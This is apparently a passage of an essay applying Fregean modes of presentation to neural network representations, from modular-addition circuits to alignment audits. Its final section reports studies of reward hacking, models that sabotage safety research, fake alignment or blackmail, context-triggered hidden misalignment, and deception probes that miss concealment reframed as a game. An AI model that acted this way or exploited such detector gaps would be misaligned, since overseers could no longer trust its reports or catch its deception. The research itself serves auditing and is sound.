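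The Pizza algorithm starts by finding the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs sum to 4 on the dial, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line nearest the midpoint, as if each line ran through the middle of a pizza slice. This takes something like an absolute value, which the network's layers can easily compute, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates.

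The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. This weakness shows in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer *c*:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between successive numbers. The extra factor shrinks to zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. The network normally has several circles that order the numbers differently, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

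In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores on each main circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the correct answer's score responded to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two vectors, so the responses should be the same. Their cosine similarity was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the Clock network.

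So similar circles can serve different algorithms, and we could not have told from the circles which algorithm a network used. Many networks also learned the task without any circle. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out problems had circular codes, as did only 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

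The Clock and Pizza networks combine two numbers differently, but they may still represent each number under the same mode of presentation. If their circles had the same order and size, we could probably exchange their number vectors without disturbing either network. On Moschovakis's view of senses as algorithms, "5 + 11" would have a different sense in each network, while "5" could have the same sense in both.

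### What has to stay the same

These cases help us choose between three proposals about what a change must preserve to keep the same mode of presentation: the distances between activations, the algebraic structure of operations in the code (such as adding days), or the activation together with its read-out.

| Case | Distances | Algebraic structure | Activation with read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensated stretch | Different | Same | Same |
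| Re-ordered week | Different | Same | Different |
| Clock and Pizza with matching circles | Same | Same | Different |

Requiring distances to be preserved is both too strict and too lenient. By that standard, the compensated stretch gives the network a new way of thinking of Monday, although nothing the network does has changed, and two networks that use the same circle differently can't be told apart. The evidence that separately trained models share distances is also weaker than it once seemed, because chance alone produces some similarity, and more of it in larger models. The survey of representational convergence reports that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026, the apparent trend towards agreement on measures like CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

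Algebraic structure is a better guide to what a network could compute, but too many networks have it. In the orthogonal code, a matrix that moves each axis to the next turns Monday into Tuesday, Tuesday into Wednesday and so on. This matrix is a rotation in seven dimensions. Some linear map does the same for any seven linearly independent activations, so the structure is present even in a network that does not represent the order of the week. The proposal also does not account for the re-ordered week's different errors and its trouble with weekends. It is of little use for names, because no operation on "Hesperus" is comparable to adding a day.

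The remaining proposal needs a more exact statement. Let *v* be one network's encoding and *f* its later computation, and let *v*′ and *f*′ be those of another. The networks present a set of items in the same way if there is an invertible matrix *A* such that

*v*′(*r*) = *Av*(*r*) for every item *r*, and *f*′(*Ah*) = *f*(*h*) for every activation *h* in the region around the items.

The second condition covers both the items and the activations between them. If it covered only the items, the proposal would reduce to the last rung of the ladder, and a network that finds tomorrow by rotation would count as having the same mode of presentation as one that uses a lookup table. It also makes sense to limit *A* to linear maps, because the next weights can absorb a linear map, while undoing a more complicated deformation would take extra computation.

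This proposal handles the compensated stretch correctly, at least if we ignore noise, but it makes modes of presentation too fine-grained. If *f* includes everything the network later does, then any new fact the network learns about Mondays changes how it thinks of Monday, which is the old problem of holism. The proposal also implies that Clock and Pizza differ in how they present 5, when the difference seems to lie in how they add.

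Restricting *f* to the steps that use one item at a time, such as naming a day, finding the next one or telling whether it falls on a weekend, would help with both problems. The Clock and Pizza networks might then share a way of thinking of 5, and new facts about Mondays needn't matter. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the tasks, and two networks could share a mode of presentation for finding the next day but not for recognising weekends. That seems acceptable, since people who learned the days as a list and people who learned them from a wall calendar may well think of Monday alike for some purposes and not for others.

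Most of these difficulties concern the test of sharing, because they come from comparing different networks. A Frege case within one network largely avoids them, since the same layers process both encodings and researchers don't have to decide which distances matter.

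## Whether fine-grained content survives fine-tuning, scale and new versions

Lois Lane can admire Superman on Monday and still admire him on Friday. We explain this by supposing she thinks of him in the same way on both days. So we have to be able to identify the same mode of presentation in a thinker at different times and, if it passes the test of sharing, in different thinkers. For a language model, this means identifying it after further training, in a new version, and perhaps in a model from another company.

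After fine-tuning, scaling or a move to a new version, a feature might still track the same referent, such as April. It might also keep its place in the arrangement, between March and May, and later layers might still use the feature or its place as before. Training changes most of a network's weights a little, so two versions will never match exactly. It is more useful to ask whether the referent, the arrangement or the use has changed, and by how much.

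### A new arrangement within one prompt

The arrangement can change without any training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that listed the words along a random walk across the grid, so each word came just before one of its neighbours. Once the prompt was long enough, the averages of each word's activations over the last 50 tokens formed the same grid in the later layers. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring used to generate the prompt.

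To measure the change, they used the sum

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the prompt's graph links words *i* and *j* and 0 otherwise. The sum falls as linked words move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues also moved the last word's activation to another word's position along the top two principal components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. So the new arrangement affects the output, though it doesn't fully explain it.

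The weekdays gave a different result. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in shuffled order, the ordinary week stayed in the top two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first, then the new order once it had seen enough examples.

*E* fell in the third and fourth components as the prompt grew, which wouldn't be expected if the new ring were a by-product of the old one. A by-product was possible in principle because the smaller waves in a weekday code put the days in other orders, and the shuffled order might have matched one of them.

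Monday therefore has two sets of neighbours in a single activation, and the prompt affects which set guides the answer. This looks like two ways of thinking of Monday, but the referent may also have changed. In a list of arbitrary word pairs, "Monday" might stand for a place in a puzzle rather than a day.

The new arrangements are also of little use outside the task that produces them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models continued the walk reliably when it was part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, even though the geometry was just as good.

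In a harder task, the prompt gave a walk and then examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. The models got at most about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Guessing among the neighbours seen in the walk would get 33% for a one-step rule. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on lines but failed on grids, though current models are much stronger.

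### Shape before use

A similar gap between geometry and its use appears during training. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of one circle or helix over time. It examines publicly released checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo 2 7B. The geometry of numbers, months and hours reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens of text. The model's ability to answer questions such as "What is three months after March?" reached half its final level only after 84 or 630 billion tokens, depending on the subject, which is 4 or 30 times as much text.

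The two scales differ, so the exact size of the lag means little. But the order of events fits the deflationary reading well, since a model could first learn which months occur together and only much later learn to calculate with them. So even if a circle looks the same at two checkpoints, the model could be making no use of it at the earlier one.

Hong and colleagues also imposed geometry on models to see whether it helped them learn. They fine-tuned the checkpoint at 9 billion tokens on 7,000 addition problems, adding a penalty that increased as CKA decreased between the model's number activations and an ideal helix. The model reached 90% accuracy on new problems after 1,400 training steps and ended at 99.9%. It ended at 61.9% without the penalty, and never reached 50% when the numbers on the helix were shuffled.

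This is good evidence that the arrangement matters while a model is learning to add, but it seems to matter less afterwards. The same penalty reduced accuracy in models that already got more than about 80% of problems right, and moving a trained model's activations onto the ideal helix never helped. Replacing a number's helix coordinates with another number's still ruined the answers, so the models did read numbers from those directions. A later version could therefore have a neater helix than an earlier one but the same mode of presentation for numbers.

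Imposed geometry can also disappear. In small models, Hong and colleagues excluded some three-digit numbers from all arithmetic training problems and used the penalty to place those numbers' vectors on the helix. The models then added these numbers correctly up to 99% of the time. Without the penalty, the larger of these models reached at most about 11%. When the penalty ended, further training overwrote the vectors' positions and accuracy fell. The numbers occurred only in ordinary web text, where predicting the next word apparently didn't require the helix.

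### Base models and chat models

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model by training it on instructions and conversations. The shapes mostly survive this further training. Tiblias and colleagues found that, for all but three of their tasks, the best-fitting shape for a chat model tended to be among the three best for its base model. The rings of dates were tighter in the chat models.

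The models' accuracy changed much less predictably. The Llama base models did far worse than the chat versions on these tasks, while some Qwen and Gemma base models did markedly better. Models whose representations have similar shapes can therefore perform quite differently, although some base models may have scored lower only because they were worse at following the question format.

Fine-tuning may mainly affect the directions most closely tied to the model's next prediction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, measuring how far activations lie from their nearest neighbours relative to their overall spread. In those directions, this ratio fell in all eight pairs, from 0.31–0.40 to 0.21–0.27. It didn't change in the other directions.

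Comparisons of this kind can go wrong if the two models read different text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) sorted the activations of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B by quantities such as how surprising the latest token was. In both models, the average activations formed a curve for each quantity. When both models read the same web text, the two curves ran in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for every quantity but one. When the chat model read its own replies and the base model read web text, the similarities were negative for every quantity, from −0.06 to −0.38.

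Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the curves rotated between the base model reading web text and the chat model reading chats. They found nearly the same rotation within the chat model when they replaced its replies with another model's, so most of the change depended on whose words the model was reading rather than on fine-tuning. It is less clear how well the curves kept their shape, because an appendix reports a CKA of at least 0.79 for six of eight quantities, while the main text gives 0.2–0.5.

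A rotation between two networks is harmless if the later weights compensate for it. They can't compensate here, because the chat model uses the same later layers whoever wrote the text. The two curves could therefore affect its output differently, although some curves affect it very little. For example, steering along the chat model's curve for its own uncertainty barely changed how uncertain its predictions were.

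### Features that seem new

Crosscoders make the same comparison using individual features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each piece of text, it selects one set of active dictionary items, each with two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. Earlier researchers found items whose base-model direction had zero length and suggested that chat training had created these features.

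Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this method can mistake an old feature for a new one. The standard crosscoder keeps its lists short by charging each active item

*f* × (‖*d*_base‖ + ‖*d*_chat‖),

where *f* is how active the item is and the *d*s are its two directions. Suppose that both models have a concept, with directions of length 1. One shared item costs 2*f*. One item for the base model and another for the chat model cost *f* + *f*, which is the same. Training therefore has no reason to prefer the shared item, and the crosscoder may list one concept as two, each apparently unique to one model. It may also shrink the base model's direction to zero if the concept is present there but weaker.

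To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each "chat-only" item's direction best helps rebuild each model's activations. If the amounts for the two models are close, the item isn't new. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only items failed this check. A crosscoder that allows only a fixed number of active items did much better, because listing one concept twice uses up two places.

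Some features did seem specific to the chat model. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" but much less to "When are people scared?", and another responded when the user said something false. Minder and colleagues added such features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, adding the most chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

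Comparisons across training have similar artefacts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sorts features into emerging, maintained and vanishing by their causal effects at different checkpoints. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that the share of features that peak early and then decay can depend on the choice of checkpoints. For Pythia 1B, it was 24.1% with the very earliest checkpoints and 0.02% without them.

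A crosscoder treats two features as the same if they are active on the same text, so it tracks something closer to a referent than to a mode of presentation. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. We would need to make that distinction before saying that a chat model has a new way of thinking of an old subject.

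### Larger models and other families

If modes of presentation are shared, we might expect them to become more alike as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains their argument. Some training methods, like word2vec, give two items more similar vectors the more their rate of co-occurrence exceeds chance. If pictures and captions both recorded the world without loss, items would co-occur at the same rates in both, and the similarities between their vectors would match. The assumption of no loss is the argument's weak point, since a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

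Huh and colleagues also found that language models' similarity to vision models increased with capability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of this increase came from model size. For two sets of unrelated random activations with *d* dimensions and *n* items, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and the 1,024 items used in these studies. Researchers also tend to report the highest score across all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score more likely by chance.

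Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which items correspond. If *s* is the real score and *τ* is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. A score of 0.6 with a *τ* of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, it stayed near 0.85.

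Even this agreement falls as the number of items grows. The essay reports that Koepke and colleagues (2026) compared a vision model and a language model on the single nearest neighbour of each item. Agreement dropped from about 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.1% with 15 million. Chance agreement fell faster, from about one in a thousand to one in 15 million, so agreement rose from roughly 140 times chance to 15,000 times chance. This makes the drop less damaging than it sounds. Agreement between two language models of different sizes stayed steady, and that pair is more like a model and its next version.

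You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement isn't limited to near neighbours. For each model, they connected all the items with the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted how many links two models shared. This overlap also survived the correction and generally increased with capability. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

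So if "between March and May" is enough for a mode of presentation of April, two models could well share it, but they are less likely to share one that depends on exact distances. But these studies used large mixed collections of pictures and captions, so two models could have a high overall score and still differ on one small family such as the months. Similarly, networks can share the same Fourier spikes in their representations of numbers and still differ in whether a probe can read the last digit. The scores also don't measure whether the models use what they share.

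### A test of stability

To test whether the months keep their mode of presentation from one version of a model to the next, researchers would have to measure both the arrangement and its use:

1. Fix the items and the prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues have a set of 84 questions about months that would do. Both versions should read exactly the same text, given what Asvin G. and Lindsey found. Average the activations for each month at the same token position.
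2. Correlate the 66 distances between months in the two versions, as Laakso and Cottrell did with colour samples.
3. Shuffle the names of the months in one version and repeat the calculation many times. If the real correlation came from a search for the best layer, repeat the search for each shuffle. Shuffle whole months and not single prompts, because prompts about the same month aren't independent.
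4. Make the same causal intervention in both versions, such as replacing April's coordinates with July's, and compare how often the answer changes as predicted. Divide this by the effect of replacing the whole activation, since the same layer may matter more in one version than in the other.

The shuffles are less informative for small sets. If both versions had a perfect circle of weekdays, 14 of the 5,040 possible shuffles, or one in 360, would match as well as the real order. For months, it would be 24 in about 479 million. Two models trained on similar text could also beat the shuffles easily, because the statistics of the text could give both of them a circle. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the last step.

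Suppose the old version represents the months as a circle and uses that circle, and two possible new versions answer the same questions as well as it does. The numbers are invented.

| | Old version | Shape kept, use lost | Shape changed, use kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances with the old version | 1 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Answers that change as predicted after a swap on the circle | 90% | 6% | No circle to swap |
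| Answers that change as predicted after a swap of all directions that carry the month | 92% | 91% | 90% |

In the version that keeps the shape but no longer uses it, other directions now encode the month. The activation as a whole still represents April, and a probe could still find April between March and May, but this position no longer helps explain the answers. If the position was a mode of presentation in the old version, it isn't one for these questions in the new version. It might still be one for another task, so researchers should repeat the swaps on several tasks.

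The version that changes the shape but keeps the use also still represents April, and the low correlation doesn't show that the mode of presentation has changed. The distances might have changed through a stretch that the later weights undo, in which case the mode of presentation is the same. Or the model might have replaced a method that relied on the order of the months with a lookup table. Researchers could tell these apart by adding noise to the activation for April, scaled to allow for any stretch. If the old version then tends to answer as if the question were about March or May, and the new version is just as likely to answer as if it were about October, the model still represents April but has lost a mode of presentation of it.

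## Whether alignment audits need to know how a model thinks of something

An alignment audit checks whether a model has harmful habits or goals, such as deceiving users or cheating on its tasks. Auditors can report two kinds of finding about a model's internal states. A reference-level finding concerns what a state is about, for example that a feature tracks deception. A sense-level finding also covers how the model represents that thing, for example that it represents hiding a fault from a buyer as winning a game rather than as deceiving someone.

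An audit that recorded only whom Oedipus wanted to marry would have identified Jocasta, but it couldn't have predicted how he would react to learning that she was his mother. Auditors of AI models face the same problem if the way a model represents an act affects what it does later. Experiments in which models learn the same behaviour under different descriptions provide the best evidence that it might.

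### The same behaviour under another description

A model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent it by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour to the training examples, without changing the replies the model learns from. Developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

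In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but still often used capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three other datasets, including one of insecure code and one that contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

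The content of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, one effective prompt told the model that the code it writes often has a subtle error. A nearly identical prompt that instead told the model that users often ask for code gave no protection.

In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on four kinds of flawed training data. In one test, the data taught a model to agree with users about maths even when they were wrong. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. In general, the more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

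Anthropic applied the technique to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported on models trained on coding tasks with tests that the models could cheat. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but didn't become broadly misaligned.

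Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The five runs that learned to hack without inoculation scored 0.25–0.36. Inoculated runs hacked too, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

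The UK AI Security Institute got less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that open models reliably learned to hack but became misaligned inconsistently. They trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, and the highest scores on two of the main misalignment tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is only modest evidence against inoculation prompting, because they ran each prompt once and used a training setting that they later found tends to weaken the effect.

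### When the wording works as a switch

If inoculation changes how a model understands its own behaviour, paraphrases of the prompt should work and irrelevant prompts shouldn't. Riché and Warncke tested this in seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They report that irrelevant prompts, such as one giving the model the persona of a chess player, sometimes suppressed bad behaviour too. When they replaced a single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings of it, most of the protection against emergent misalignment often disappeared. Their explanation is that a model can learn to show a habit only when a particular piece of text is present, so removing the text hides the habit regardless of what the text meant.

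Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found such hidden behavior by adding parts of the training context to the test questions. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions also mentioned a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that mention.

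Another of their datasets contained answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the same format as those answers. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in most runs. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when that instruction was present, and was often substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model responding to the instruction's meaning would have treated the two differently.

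Meaning does matter in some cases. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt led to 11.6% misaligned answers, but a prompt asking for right answers led to none. Tan's failed near-copy also shows that a fixed piece of text isn't always enough. The results therefore probably reflect both learning what the description conveys and learning to react to its words, and only the first could be evidence for a sense-level difference.

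### Permitted and forbidden hacks

Even where meaning matters, the explanation may not need modes of presentation. A hack the developer has permitted is a different act from one the developer has forbidden, just as borrowing a car differs from stealing it. A model that learns "I hack when I'm allowed to" and one that learns "I hack when I'm not allowed to" have therefore learned about different kinds of act. Their later behaviour could differ because the referents differ, in which case coarse-grained content is enough to explain it.

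The mathematics of inoculation doesn't mention modes of presentation either. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares how likely the original model is to give reply *y* to request *x* with the inoculation prompt (*C*ₛ) and without it (*C*₀):

*A*(*x*, *y*) = log *π*₀(*y* | *x*, *C*ₛ) − log *π*₀(*y* | *x*, *C*₀).

Adding the prompt reduces the change training has to make in proportion to *A*. Suppose the original model hacks 1% of the time without the prompt and 50% of the time with it, and training makes hacking certain. Training has to multiply the probability of hacking by 100 without the prompt but only by 2 with it, so there is much less pressure to change the model in ways that would affect other situations.

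This fits the correlations that Wichers and colleagues found. It also fits a comment on *Inoculation prompting* by a member of one inoculation project, who doubts that the technique works by making the model's behaviour match its instructions. In the commenter's view, the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

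The formula does not explain why a prompt makes hacking more likely, and part of the reason could be how the model represents hacking. To test this, researchers could train models on identical hacks while separately varying whether the prompt permits the hack and how it describes it. For example, a program that just prints the expected answers could be accurately described as "taking a shortcut" or as "fooling the grader", and the prompt could permit or forbid it under either description.

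If later misbehaviour depended only on whether the hack was permitted, we could explain it by saying that the two descriptions refer to different acts, one permitted and one not. If the description still made a difference when the permission was the same, how the model represents the hack would be a better explanation. The two descriptions would have to make the hack equally likely before training, because that likelihood alone predicts some of the protection. Each description would also need many paraphrases, so that the model couldn't react to a fixed phrase. None of the experiments above combines all these controls.

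### Harmfulness and refusal

Distinct referents also explain a result that might look like a difference in sense. Although language models learn to refuse harmful requests, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate internal signals for harm and refusal. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

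The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. They therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

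This is good causal evidence of two representations, but they represent different things rather than one thing in two ways. Harmfulness is a property of the request and refusal is something the model does, so a reference-level audit can report the difference.

The difference still matters in practice. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 as a detector, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) trains the two directions to move together, so that a model that recognises harm also refuses.

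### Probes for deception under different descriptions

A probe for deception would be more useful to auditors if it worked however a prompt described the situation. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations for factual statements after an instruction to be honest from activations for the same statements after an instruction to be deceptive. The wording of these two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes did on new data, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

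They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697. The scores in the bottom row of the table somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked each pair by its score on the same dataset. But probes trained on examples from the dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations for those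 nine contained the information needed to detect dishonesty.

*Rift* (2026) found better transfer, with an average AUC of 0.873 within a family of models when probes were trained on role-played lies and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse. Prompt length may explain some of this transfer. When the researchers made honest prompts as long as the deceptive ones, transfer between two families stayed at 0.87–0.90, but transfer involving a third collapsed or reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some directions that mark truth in every domain tested and others that work in only one, which may explain why studies disagree.

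Most of these tests also change the referent, since a bluff in a game and a lie told under pressure are different acts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to changing only the presentation. One probe trained on arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements, but its AUC was 0.96 when the prompt told the model to assess whether the statements were true. The instruction doesn't change whether a statement is true, but it may simply have made the model work out something it would otherwise have ignored.

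A probe can also fail because it has learned to detect the wrong property, even if the model represents every case in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model represents itself as being tested. These probes classified over 94% of ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on data that separated format from purpose did much better.

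### A detector that misses one description

Suppose a sales assistant hides a car's faulty brakes from buyers. An auditor tests a deception detector on 400 such conversations. The assistant's instructions describe what it is doing in one of four ways, with 100 conversations for each.

| Description in the instructions | Cases caught |
|---|---|
| Lying to the customer | 95 of 100 |
| Keeping quiet about a fault | 95 of 100 |
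| Protecting the company's profit | 95 of 100 |
| Winning a sales game | 40 of 100 |

The detector catches 325 of the 400 cases, or 81%, but it catches only 40 of the 100 that describe sales as a game. Those cases account for 60 of the 75 misses. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the margin of error on 40 out of 100 is about 10 percentage points. The 81% average would therefore be a poor guide to performance if companies often described sales this way. If nine out of ten real cases came from such companies, the detector would catch only about 46% of them.

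Reporting this gap requires only a separate score for each description. Explaining it takes more work, because the same numbers could arise in several ways:

- The detector may react to wording. Rephrasing the fourth description without words such as "game" and "win" would then restore most of its accuracy.
- The detector's scores may be lower for all conversations about the game, honest or not. The AUC within that group would still be high, and a lower threshold would solve the problem.
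- The referent may have changed. If the buyers were actors who knew about the brakes, nobody would be deceived, and the detector would be right not to respond. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on a related problem, role-played personas that contradict the facts.
- The model may represent the same concealment, from the same unsuspecting buyers, as a move in a game.

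Only the last of these is a sense-level explanation, and the auditor might not need it even if it were true. Training the detector on examples that describe sales as a game could raise the fourth score to 95% without anyone knowing how the model represents those examples. The explanation would be most useful for predicting results under untested descriptions. If the model represents the concealment as a move in a game, the detector should also do badly when the instructions call it a tournament or a wager, but not when they call it closing a deal. An auditor could record these predictions before testing and check whether they are more accurate than predictions based on similar vocabulary.

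### What auditors can verify

Behavioural tests can vary descriptions without a theory of sense. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models' tendency to manipulate under five framings, from forbidding it to permitting it, and rewrote each framing twice to check that the results didn't depend on the exact wording. The measured effect of framing stayed between 0.078 and 0.095 in a bargaining task and between 0.029 and 0.034 in a sales task. Incentive mattered more than framing in bargaining, and task difficulty mattered more than framing in sales.

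Behavioural testing can miss a problem if nobody thinks of the right descriptions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to somebody who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. An auditor with no reason to ask about fishing would have passed this model. But looking at the training data would have given the auditor a reason, so this result isn't yet an argument for sense-level findings.

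Sense-level labels are also harder to check. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and incorrectly answered a question it otherwise gets right. Auditors can apply that definition without knowing how the model thinks of lying, but they have no equally simple way to check whether it represents a lie as a move in a game.

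Asking a model how it thinks of something isn't reliable. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and judged its own hacks more kindly. By these measures, it thought of hacking as good behaviour. But when it then learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found, in a two-task setting, that a prompt during training works better than preparing the model beforehand.

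Training on documents that linked hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect after the model learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add a new association more easily than override an old one. An auditor who relied on the model's stated view of hacking would have made the wrong prediction.

Nobody has shown that geometry does better. The inoculation experiments compared behaviour and didn't measure how activations were arranged. The probes for deception and harm depend on examples people had already labelled, so they can't reveal a description nobody had thought of. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception doesn't always go with success at controlling it.

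To support the claim that the sales assistant thinks of its concealment as a game, researchers would need to find a part of the activation that differs between the two ways of representing the act while the facts about the buyer and the brakes stay fixed. Swapping that part should change the assistant's later behaviour as predicted, without changing its answers about who knows what. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

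### Which questions need which level

Most of what auditors currently ask needs only reference-level findings, often combined with behavioural tests.

| Audit question | Level needed | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector work under every description we expect? | Reference | A separate score for each description |
| Does this signal track harm, or only refusal? | Reference | Steering, followed by a question about harm |
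| Does the model treat permitted and forbidden hacks differently? | Reference | Tests that change only the permission |
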